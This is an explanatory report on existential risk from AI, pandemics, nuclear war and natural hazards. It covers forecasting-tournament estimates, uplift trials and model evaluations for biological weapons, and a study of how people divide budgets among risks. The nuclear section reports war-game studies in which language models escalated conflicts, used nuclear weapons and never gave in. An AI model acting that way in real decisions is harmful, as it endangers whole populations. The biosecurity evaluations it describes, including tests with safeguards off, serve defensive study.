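- Climate risk is down. The worst emissions scenario now looks out of reach, and scientists have narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
- Nuclear risk is up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on arms reduction had withdrawn.
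- The picture for pandemics is mixed. Vaccines against Covid arrived within a year, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on pathogens continued.
- The picture for AI is also mixed. Governments began to take the risk seriously while the largest technology companies began to race. Ord was somewhat reassured that language models learn about human values from text and are not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents from them, as companies since have.

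The first item includes both emissions cuts, which lower the hazard itself, and better knowledge of the climate, which shows that the hazard was lower than people feared. Only the emissions cuts can count as a benefit of climate policy.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of Clancy's forecasts, brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the rest were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. They debated in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

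A summary by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives these medians for superforecasters. The last column is the second divided by the first.

| Source | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
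| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Non-anthropogenic (not caused by humans) | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. AI ranks first among their extinction risks because they thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely to end in extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments people inhabit.

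The experts gave higher figures, with a median of 6% for extinction from all causes by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. AI specialists put extinction from AI at 3%. A commenter on the announcement gives the experts' median for nuclear extinction as 0.55%. Their median for engineered pathogens was 1%, the figure Clancy used. The two groups differed most on AI, at least in percentage points.

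Hadshar also gives medians for 2030 and 2050. We can convert these into cumulative hazards, then divide the increase over each period by its length in years to get an average yearly hazard. The next table shows the results in millionths, treating the period to 2030 as eight years. In the same units, the running example uses 1,000 for AI and 100 for nuclear war.

| Source of extinction and group | To 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
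|---|---|---|---|
| AI, specialists | 25 | 540 | 390 |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.1 | 15 | 70 |
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Non-anthropogenic, superforecasters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The non-anthropogenic hazard stays nearly constant at about one in two million a year, as the fossil record would suggest. The nuclear hazard rises tenfold. Specialists and superforecasters disagreed about both the size and the timing of the AI hazard. Specialists had it peaking between 2030 and 2050, while superforecasters had it still rising after that.

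A later project brought together 22 people whose estimates of the risk from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of 250. In an interview, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, says their estimates for the next 1,000 years were much closer (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*). The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in that period at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, but also the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. If the sceptics place most of the danger after 2100, a forecast that stops at 2100 leaves out most of the risk they see.

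### What the forecasters were asked

The main question on AI was the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given date. Karger describes the forecasts as the likelihood that each source would be "responsible for" extinction. Both wordings describe the cumulative incidence. With risks this small, it hardly matters if some forecasters gave the net probability instead.

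The wording matters more in a survey that followed the tournament. Participants assumed that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070 and gave the probability of human extinction by 2100, with no cause specified. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Taken literally, the question covers every source, so this figure should be compared with the 1% they had given for extinction from all causes, and assuming advanced AI did not change their total. Hadshar instead compares it with the 0.225% they had given for extinction *caused by AI*, and concludes that assuming such AI more than quadrupled their estimate of AI risk. It is unclear whether participants were estimating the risk from AI alone or from all causes.

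### Why the parts do not add up to the total

The superforecasters' estimates for the separate sources imply a combined cumulative hazard of 0.0047, or a 0.47% risk of extinction by 2100. This is less than half of the 1% they gave as the total risk, whereas Ord's estimates for the separate sources combine to slightly more than his total.

The shortfall is larger for nearer dates. For 2050, their medians for AI, nuclear war and non-anthropogenic causes sum to about 0.04%, against a stated total of 0.3%. Forecasts for pathogens were not collected for that date, but their figure for 2100 is far too small to explain the difference. For catastrophes, their figures for the individual sources come to about 8%, close to their total of 9%. The experts' figures for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens combine to 4.5%, out of 6%, so their proportional shortfall is between these two.

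Dangers missing from the list, such as unknown technologies or combinations like a war followed by an epidemic, seem unlikely to explain the forecasts. They would have to be more likely than AI to end humanity by 2100, and to account for more than 80% of the total extinction risk by 2050. That seems too much for dangers that nobody described, and it would be odd for them to matter so much more for extinction than for catastrophe.

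The medians for individual sources also need not add up to the median for the total. If three forecasters each give 1% to a different source and zero to the other two, the median for every source is zero but the median total is 1%. This effect shrinks when the same people are the most worried about every source, and it would disappear if every participant ranked in the same place on every question. The institute found that forecasts were highly correlated across topics, so the effect probably explains some but not all of the gap.

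The samples also differed. The biological forecasts come from a single round of answers in the later survey, because the institute's funders worried that questions about extinction from engineered pathogens might give people dangerous ideas. Experts in different fields answered for different sources, so the expert figures may combine beliefs that no one person holds.

Overlap cannot explain the shortfall in the superforecasters' sum, because double counting makes a sum too large. Nor can people's well-known tendency to give a category more total probability when they consider its parts one by one. That tendency might have raised Ord's sum, but it would have made the superforecasters' shortfall smaller.

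The explanation may be that people handle very small probabilities badly. Another commenter on the tournament's announcement cites a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there, but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants. Someone thinking in percentages may well choose 1% to mean "very unlikely", then give much smaller numbers when asked about each source separately. Karger accepts that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of such improbable events.

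The discrepancy affects the value of reducing a risk. For a biosecurity programme, the superforecasters' separate figures imply a background risk of about 0.46% by 2100, while their total implies 0.99%. If the risk stayed at the same level indefinitely, humanity's expected future would be about twice as long under the lower figure.

### Whose forecasts to believe

Published estimates span a much wider range than the tournament's forecasts. Aird's database includes a median of 19% for extinction before 2100, from the 2008 Oxford conference that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used. At the other end, Hadshar's comparison includes Fodor's estimate of 0.0005% for AI by 2120, listed with the extinction forecasts although definitions vary. That is a twenty-thousandth of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI over the same period.

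To reward accuracy on questions that nobody can score for decades, the tournament's organizers paid the participants who best predicted one another's forecasts. The top fifth at this task gave lower risk estimates, with a median for extinction from AI by 2100 of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among specialists. But skill at predicting forecasts may not reflect skill at predicting events, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other.

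The experts were an unusual group too. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most interested in the subject. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts. The 22 people in the later project spent 50 to 100 hours on the question and barely converged, so more discussion is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

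All the tournament's forecasts date from before 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The AI figures therefore show what people believed before most of them had used a capable language model, and quoting those figures as current opinion would be misleading. The asteroid and volcano figures are much less out of date.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues from this kind of disagreement that governments should not rely on such forecasts for AI at all. The argument is persuasive about the exact numbers. But a government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide how much to spend on each danger, and its budget will imply some view of their relative size. The superforecasters and the experts disagreed about the probability of the AI risk, but both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among risks.

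### How the number of sources changes the answer

When many uncertain dangers are ranked, the top one is often there because someone overestimated it, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*. *Are top existential risk estimates 50 000 times too high*, a blog post from June 2026, illustrates this by simulating 100 threats. Most have a tiny true probability, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. In the median run, the estimate for the top-ranked threat is about 60,000 times its true probability.

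Under these assumptions, the top estimate would be about 100,000 times too high. The highest of 100 random errors usually lies about two and a half standard deviations above the average, and one standard deviation here is a factor of 100. With ten threats instead of 100, the top estimate would be roughly 1,000 times too high. If errors were usually within a factor of three, as Ord believes his are, it would be only a few times too high.

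The post's author estimates the size of the error from how much forecasters disagreed, which probably overstates the curse. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one source tended to give high estimates for the others, and an error that raises every estimate equally cannot change which source ranks first. The author calls the result highly uncertain. Still, the direction of the bias is right, and because the largest source dominates a sum of hazards, exaggerating it exaggerates the total by almost as much.

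Counting more sources can also make extinction look nearly certain. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, consider civilisations that face N independent threats. For each threat, they assume total ignorance about the fraction of civilisations that survive it, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average is one half. Because the threats are independent, the averages multiply, and the expected chance of surviving all of them is

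1/2^N

With four threats, this is 6.25%. Splitting disease into natural and engineered pathogens makes five threats and lowers the figure to 3.1%, though nothing about the world has changed. With the nine rows of Ord's list, it is 0.2%.

This happens because "ignorance" is taken to mean that every survival probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The average cumulative hazard is then 1, ten times the value for AI over a century in the running example, and each source added to the list adds another 1. A consistent modeller who split one source in two would divide its hazard between the parts. If the parts are alike, each has an expected survival of 0.707 instead of 0.5, since 0.707 × 0.707 is about 0.5. The total then stays the same however finely the list is divided.

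Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin then add an argument from our place in history. Suppose civilisations that survive their early threats eventually contain R times as many people as those that don't. If most civilisations survived, most people would live in large, old ones. We live in a young one, which is some evidence that few survive. With R equal to a million, the chance of long-term survival falls from 50% to 7% for one threat, and from 6.25% to about 0.06% for four. The argument assumes that we are a random sample of all the people who actually exist, which is controversial. If we are instead a random sample of everyone who might have existed, the chance of survival does not fall. The three researchers disagree among themselves about which assumption is right.

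Even if that step is granted, the result depends heavily on dangers nobody has listed. In two of their examples, half of civilisations survive each threat and the expected number of threats is about three, but the examples differ in how quickly the probability of facing many more threats falls. Before the update, both give civilisation a roughly 40% chance of survival. Afterwards, with R at a billion, the chance is about 2% if large numbers of threats are very improbable, and about four in a million if they are somewhat less improbable.

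## Evidence on whether AI raises or lowers the other hazards

Nobody has measured how much AI changes the chance that disease, nuclear war or a natural disaster ends humanity. Researchers have measured smaller effects, such as whether a language model helps a beginner finish a laboratory task, but converting those results into a hazard multiplier, m, requires several assumptions. For disease, m is probably above 1 at present. For nuclear war, it is unclear whether m is above or below 1. For natural disasters, m is probably a little below 1, but that hazard is so small that the change hardly affects the total hazard.

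### How far each kind of evidence reaches

We can split the hazard from deliberate pandemics into three factors:

hazard = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt releases a pathogen able to kill everyone × chance that nobody then survives

AI could change all three factors, and the multiplier m is the product of the changes. If AI doubled the second factor but helped the police stop half of all attempts, m would be 1. Most of the research concerns only part of the second factor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

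| Kind of evidence | What researchers observe | What they must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | How well people do a task with and without AI | The gain carries over to skilled attackers and whole projects |
| Capability test | How well a model answers questions or plans work | People can turn its answers into results |
| Simulation | What a model chooses in an invented crisis | Governments would give a model such a role |
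| Conditional forecast | How likely people think a disaster is if AI reaches a certain level | People can judge the probability of rare events |

Forecasts come closest to estimating the quantity used in the model, but they rely least on measurement. Even a perfect forecast of a disaster would not show how often such a disaster kills everyone.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of practical work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without a teacher. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no chatbots. The other half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous requests. The tasks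 modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and no individual task showed a significant difference either. There were weaker signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and those with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

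Nine people finished, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Nine finishers are also far too few to confirm or exclude small gains, which could compound. If a project had five independent steps and AI made success at each one 1.42 times as likely, completing the project would become almost six times as likely.

The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it did not test whether a beginner could carry out a whole project. Its most serious limitation is that the models all date from August 2025 or earlier. Hong and colleagues say the result may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk.

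Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to examine a planning step done entirely on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 60 AI-assisted participants had used a plan that could have worked, although the original analysis had counted 56 as getting this step right. Of the 48 who failed, 31 had a faulty plan, and the models had often given them wrong advice. The original count had made a lack of hand skills look like the main obstacle, because only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed.

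Some of those 31 might have failed anyway. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A null result caused partly by bad advice is less reassuring than one caused by poor manual skill, because advice improves with each new model.

AI already helps beginners much more with biology work on a computer than with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave beginners up to 13 hours for biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they did better than experts on several of the tests. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review this research in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that AI's help is real but mainly digital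 so far.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes another large trial, which found less help from AI. In it, 527 teams played attackers, and 67 specialists assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. Overall, the help from AI stayed below the researchers' threshold for concern. It slightly exceeded that threshold for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material and could not plausibly end humanity. Biological weapons gave the least concern. The trials use such different tasks and thresholds that averaging their results would mean little.

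### People who already have the skills

Beginners are probably not the main extinction threat. An amateur who made a known pathogen might start a terrible epidemic, but no known disease has come close to killing everyone. Extinction would more likely require a new pathogen, made by people with training and money. Chan and colleagues expect organised groups to turn information from AI into practical results more easily than lone attackers can. States would gain proportionally less because they can already do most of the work, but even a modest gain for a state could matter more.

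AI developers test for both kinds of help. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections. In June 2026 it also placed the more capable Mythos 5 below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without its safeguards.

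OpenAI's two upper levels are High and Critical. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three GPT-5.6 models High for biological and chemical risk. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the same rating in October 2026 to GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that passed the High mark on three of its four tests. Both companies therefore treat their best models as able to give serious help with known weapons, but as still below the companies' highest thresholds.

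The companies test their own models, and a cautious company may apply the safeguards for a threshold before it is sure that its model has reached that threshold. Outside groups also do some of the testing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests with OpenAI's filters off, in which the model scored highly on every biology test and beat all previously tested models on three.

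There is less independent evidence on new weapons. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 stays below CB-2, and notes that the finding depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test it knew of for that threshold dated from May 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try an unrestricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra. They found it weak at combining known ideas into new threats. But they deliberately asked simple, open-ended questions, as a non-specialist would, so a skilled attacker with a definite plan might get more out of it.

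Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. People with relevant training evidently find these models useful, but anyone who uses a company's model risks being caught. Free models run on a private computer don't carry that risk. Chan and colleagues cite a detailed assessment of 57 specialised AI tools for biology, in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source.

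Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that no AI agent is publicly known to have started a biological weapons project by itself. Such a project would count under AI in the four-source scheme, so it would not affect the multiplier for disease.

### Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on how much AI changes biological risk. The participants estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

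| Assumption | Experts' median estimate | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| No further condition | 0.3% a year | 1 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% a year | 5 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% a year | 1.3 |

If the annual biological hazard in the running example also rose fivefold, it would increase by 0.0012, which is more than the hazard from AI itself. With the two safeguards, it would increase by only 0.0001. The safeguards would then lower the total hazard about as much as removing the AI hazard would.

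The risks of epidemics and of extinction need not change by the same factor, however. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000. If AI mainly helps amateurs with known diseases, such epidemics could become five times as likely while the extinction hazard barely changes. If it mainly helps experts make new pathogens, the extinction hazard could increase more than fivefold.

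The forecasters' record on related questions is mixed. Most of them expected AI to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but tests suggested that it had done so by April 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help beginners with laboratory work. Before the laboratory trial, experts and superforecasters expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. In the trial, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it did so.

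### Defences against disease

AI can also make pandemics less likely and less deadly. During the Covid pandemic, researchers used language models trained on proteins to predict how the virus would change and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, as Chan and colleagues describe. In one project, 97% of the antimicrobial peptides an AI system designed worked in laboratory tests. The company Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a news summary from Homeland Security Newswire.

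The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million from the government and promises of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The same abilities often help both defenders and attackers. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) as OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra. But it refuses 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with 29.2% for Astra, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations, as Infobae reports. It succeeded on 61.3% of tasks supplied by working scientists, up from 44.0% for the previous version. If approval works well, researchers get most of the benefit and attackers get little, but that advantage disappears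 if somebody steals the weights or an approved user turns out to be dangerous.

Defenders also face delays that attackers can avoid. A vaccine designed in a day still has to pass clinical trials, and factories then have to make billions of doses. Attackers can prepare in secret and choose when to release a pathogen. AI that speeds up design on both sides could therefore help attackers first, unless governments have already built the factories and monitoring systems.

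If AI makes attacks x times as dangerous, defences must stop a fraction 1 − 1/x of them to bring the hazard back to its old level. That fraction is half if the danger doubles and four-fifths if it increases fivefold. Nobody has shown that AI defences can do this against a pathogen designed to defeat them. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) recommends several layers of protection because any one may fail.

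Defence should work better against natural epidemics, since nobody designs those to escape detection or vaccines. But in Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe, natural pandemics account for only about 0.3% of the combined cumulative hazard from natural and engineered pandemics, so ending them would save many lives while barely reducing the extinction hazard from disease.

For now, m for disease is more likely above 1 than below it. Our confidence in this is moderate for epidemics but low for extinction, because the evidence on new pathogens is so limited. The fivefold increase in the forecast is a reasonable high value to use in a model, though the true value could be higher. A later, more capable AI that mostly served defenders could still bring m below 1.

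### Nuclear war

AI could affect the risk of nuclear war through early-warning systems, the advice leaders get in a crisis, and the ability of nuclear weapons to survive a first strike.

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system that combined more kinds of data might make fewer such errors. But nobody can train it on real nuclear attacks between great powers, because there have been none, and an officer who has learned to trust a usually reliable system may be less willing to overrule it.

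Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run the governments of eight invented countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set three newer models against each other as the leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every game, though all-out attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model gave in, even when losing badly.

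These results are a good reason not to let such models make nuclear decisions, but they provide little evidence about the present hazard. A model in a game faces no real consequences, and much of what it learned about war comes from history and fiction, where crises that ended quietly get less attention. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The more likely danger is a leader who relies on AI for advice. To measure that danger, researchers would have to test whether people make worse decisions with a model's help than without it.

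AI might also undermine nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles on submarines and trucks so that they could still strike back after a surprise attack. AI that combined satellite images, sonar and other signals might find these weapons. A government that feared this would have a reason to launch at the first warning or to build more missiles, even if its rival could not find them. Governments can also use AI to hide their missiles, for example by planning better decoys, so it isn't obvious which side would gain.

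The same ability could make arms control easier. Software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images can also count them, which would help countries check, without sending inspectors, that a rival is keeping to a treaty. The effect on the risk of war therefore depends largely on whether governments use the software to verify an agreement or to prepare an attack. AI can also create new reasons for war, since a country may consider striking first if it expects AI to give a rival a decisive advantage.

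None of this evidence is strong enough to show whether m for nuclear war is above or below 1. A modeller could keep it at 1 and try values from 0.5 to 2. In the running example, doubling the nuclear hazard would raise the combined multiplier for the three non-AI sources only to 1.25, and removing it would lower the multiplier to 0.75.

### Natural hazards

AI could help most with asteroids. Software can search telescope images for faint moving objects that people would miss, which gives more time to act. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, so a long enough warning could save lives. AI might also improve forecasts of volcanic eruptions, but nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano. It would help mainly after the eruption, for example in planning how to grow and share food under a darkened sky.

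These uses make m for natural disasters slightly lower than 1. The direction is fairly certain, since AI offers few ways to make an eruption or an asteroid strike more likely. The effect is probably small, because most asteroids large enough to threaten the world are already known and none of those is on course to hit Earth soon.

Even eliminating the asteroid hazard would hardly change the total extinction hazard. In the running example, a rise of a third of one percent in the biological hazard would cancel the reduction. There may still be other good reasons to fund better asteroid searches, such as saving a city.

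### Present systems and later ones

If m lies between 1 and 5 for disease and between 0.5 and 2 for nuclear war, and AI at best removes the natural hazard, the combined multiplier in the running example lies between about 0.9 and 4.2. Disease accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that range, so better evidence about experts and new pathogens would narrow it much more than further war games would.

All the tests and trials concern current or recent AI systems, so in the calculation of whether to delay superintelligence, they inform the estimate of the other hazards during the delay. If those hazards were 4.2 times as high during a ten-year delay, and superintelligence then ended them, the delay would have to lower a 10% transition risk by about 1.5 percentage points to offset the risk from those hazards. If they were 0.9 times as high, the required reduction would be only about a third of a point.

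## How people divide money among several risks

How much to spend on reducing an extinction risk depends on both how likely it is to end humanity and how much it costs to reduce. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget among several extinction risks, then tested whether people find it. On average, participants spread the money too evenly and spent too little on the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

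### The best division

Suppose that several independent risks each threaten extinction. If nobody spends anything on risk i, humanity survives it with probability s_i. Spending v_i raises that probability to s_i + a_i v_i, where a_i is the risk's *addressability*, or how much a given sum of money raises the probability of surviving it. Humanity has to survive every risk, so the aim is to make the product

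S = (s_1 + a_1 v_1) × (s_2 + a_2 v_2) × …

as large as possible, while the amounts v_i add up to the budget T.

When the chance of surviving several risks is a product, it grows in the same proportion as any one factor. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity would survive with probabilities of 4% and 40%. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the first probability from 4% to 9% multiplies the total by 2.25, to 3.6%, while raising the second from 40% to 80% only doubles it, to 3.2%. A gain of five percentage points on the first risk therefore helps more than a gain of 40 points on the second. The first change also lowers the total cumulative hazard more, by 0.81 compared with 0.69.

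The first dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the proportion a_i/s_i. Elga and colleagues call the inverse of this ratio, s_i/a_i, the risk's *complacency*, c_i. It is the amount of money that would double the chance of surviving the risk if each dollar kept adding the same amount to that chance. When complacency is low, the first dollar does a lot of good. Each dollar spent raises the complacency by one dollar, because the same absolute gain is a smaller proportion of a higher chance.

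The best plan starts with the risk that has the lowest complacency and spends on it alone until its complacency equals the next lowest. From then on it divides the money equally between those two until they draw level with a third, and so on until the budget runs out. If k risks receive money, each of them gets

v_i = T/k + (c̄ − c_i)

where c̄ is the average complacency of those k risks before any spending. The right k is the largest one for which the formula gives every funded risk a positive amount.

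The following three risks and a budget of 1 show how this works.

| Risk | Survival without spending | Addressability | Complacency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |

The first 0.67 of the budget goes to A and brings it level with B. A and B share the remaining 0.33 equally, so A gets 0.83 in total, B gets 0.17, and C gets nothing. The chance of surviving all three risks doubles from 8% to 16.1%.

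| Division of the budget | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|
| 0.83 to A, 0.17 to B (the optimum) | 16.1% |
| Everything to A | 16.0% |
| In proportion to the probability of each disaster | 15.0% |
| A third to each | 13.3% |
| Everything to B, the most addressable | 12.8% |

Spending everything on B is the worst of these five plans, even though money reduces B more than it would reduce any other risk. Spending everything on A, the worst risk, does almost as well as following the formula, so a funder can ignore the formula here with little loss as long as most of the money goes to A.

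### The first experiment

In November 2023, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 people in the United States through an online platform and asked each to play the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each task gave the probabilities of three disasters and how much the whole budget, an imaginary $100 million, would lower each probability. Participants had to divide the money to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened, and explain their reasons in a text box. Each participant did six of 120 tasks, which were chosen so that the best answers ranged from funding a single risk to dividing the money almost equally. The analysis covers the 783 people who passed a catch trial, a question planted to check whether they were paying attention.

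The participants divided the money more evenly than they should have. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which for three risks runs from 0, when one risk gets everything, to 1.10, when each gets a third. The optimal divisions had a mean entropy of 0.83, while the participants' divisions had a mean of 1.03. The optimum in the example above has an entropy of 0.45. Savers choosing among pension funds also tend to divide their money equally among the funds on offer.

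Some of this evenness may come from averaging. If half the participants put all their money on one risk and half put it all on another, the average is an even split that nobody chose. The graphs plot the average answers for each task, and if the entropy figure was also calculated from those averages, it overstates how evenly individuals spread their money.

The second result is harder to explain away. Participants gave more money to the more addressable risks, as they should, but they responded much less to the baseline chance of survival. To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule of thumb that gives each risk a score:

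w_i = −β_s × (s_i / sum of all s) + β_a × (a_i / sum of all a)

Each risk's share of the budget is then proportional to exp(w_i). The rule adds survival and addressability as separate considerations instead of taking their ratio. The weights that best fitted the participants' answers were 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for addressability. To imitate the optimal answers, the weights would have to be 3.63 and 2.98. Participants therefore gave addressability about four-fifths of its optimal weight and survival only about a quarter. Careless or random answers would have pulled both weights towards zero, but would not obviously have pulled one so much further than the other.

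With the right weights, the rule of thumb's answers correlate at 0.87 with the optimal ones. A person who never thought of dividing s by a could still do nearly as well as the formula by worrying more about the risks humanity will probably not survive. The participants also did not mistake the task for one of adding up survival probabilities. Someone who did would have put the whole budget on the most addressable risk, and the answers do not fit that pattern.

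### Changing the wording

People may have chosen badly because the ratio is hard to work out from a description of disaster probabilities. In January 2024, Elga and colleagues gave the same 120 tasks to two new groups. The first group saw the chance of *avoiding* each disaster, with and without the whole budget. The second group also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance. In the example of the two catastrophes, these factors would be 2.25 and 2. The factors rank the risks correctly because each equals 1 + T/c_i, so anyone who started with the largest factor would have funded the right risk first.

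| Version | Recruited | Kept | Weight on survival | Weight on addressability | Correlation with the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster probabilities | 1,199 | 783 | 0.97 | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Survival probabilities | 1,201 | 797 | 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.52 |
| Survival probabilities and factors | 1,203 | 492 | 0.40 | 3.31 | 0.52 |

Neither change helped. Elga and colleagues conclude that the wording made little difference, and the average answers to the same tasks were similar across versions, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.90. They also report that mean allocations did not differ at all, but this was guaranteed because the three shares in every task add up to one and so average a third in every version.

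The fitted weights suggest that the new wordings made matters slightly worse. The weight on survival fell, perhaps because people see a 4% chance of survival as a lost cause but a 96% chance of disaster as an emergency. This explanation is a guess, and Elga and colleagues say they do not know why people use the rule of thumb they do.

The three groups are also hard to compare because many people failed the catch trial. About a third failed in the first two versions and 59% in the version with multiplying factors, leaving 2,072 of 3,603 people across all three. Those who passed in the hardest version are probably better than average at such problems, but they still divided the money badly.

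The participants were members of the public who were paid $3 however well they answered, so they had no particular reason to do careful calculations. A ministry with a real budget would have analysts to do them. Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the study with policymakers before drawing strong conclusions about how societies ought to decide.

They suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk that would remain, instead of one project at a time. Risk reduction per dollar is a poor guide when overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. For the three risks above, an official would see survival chances of 16.1%, 13.3% and 12.8% and could pick the highest without doing any arithmetic. This seems sensible, but the experiments did not test it, and the labels would be no better than the estimates of survival and addressability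 behind them.

### Paying to survive one round after another

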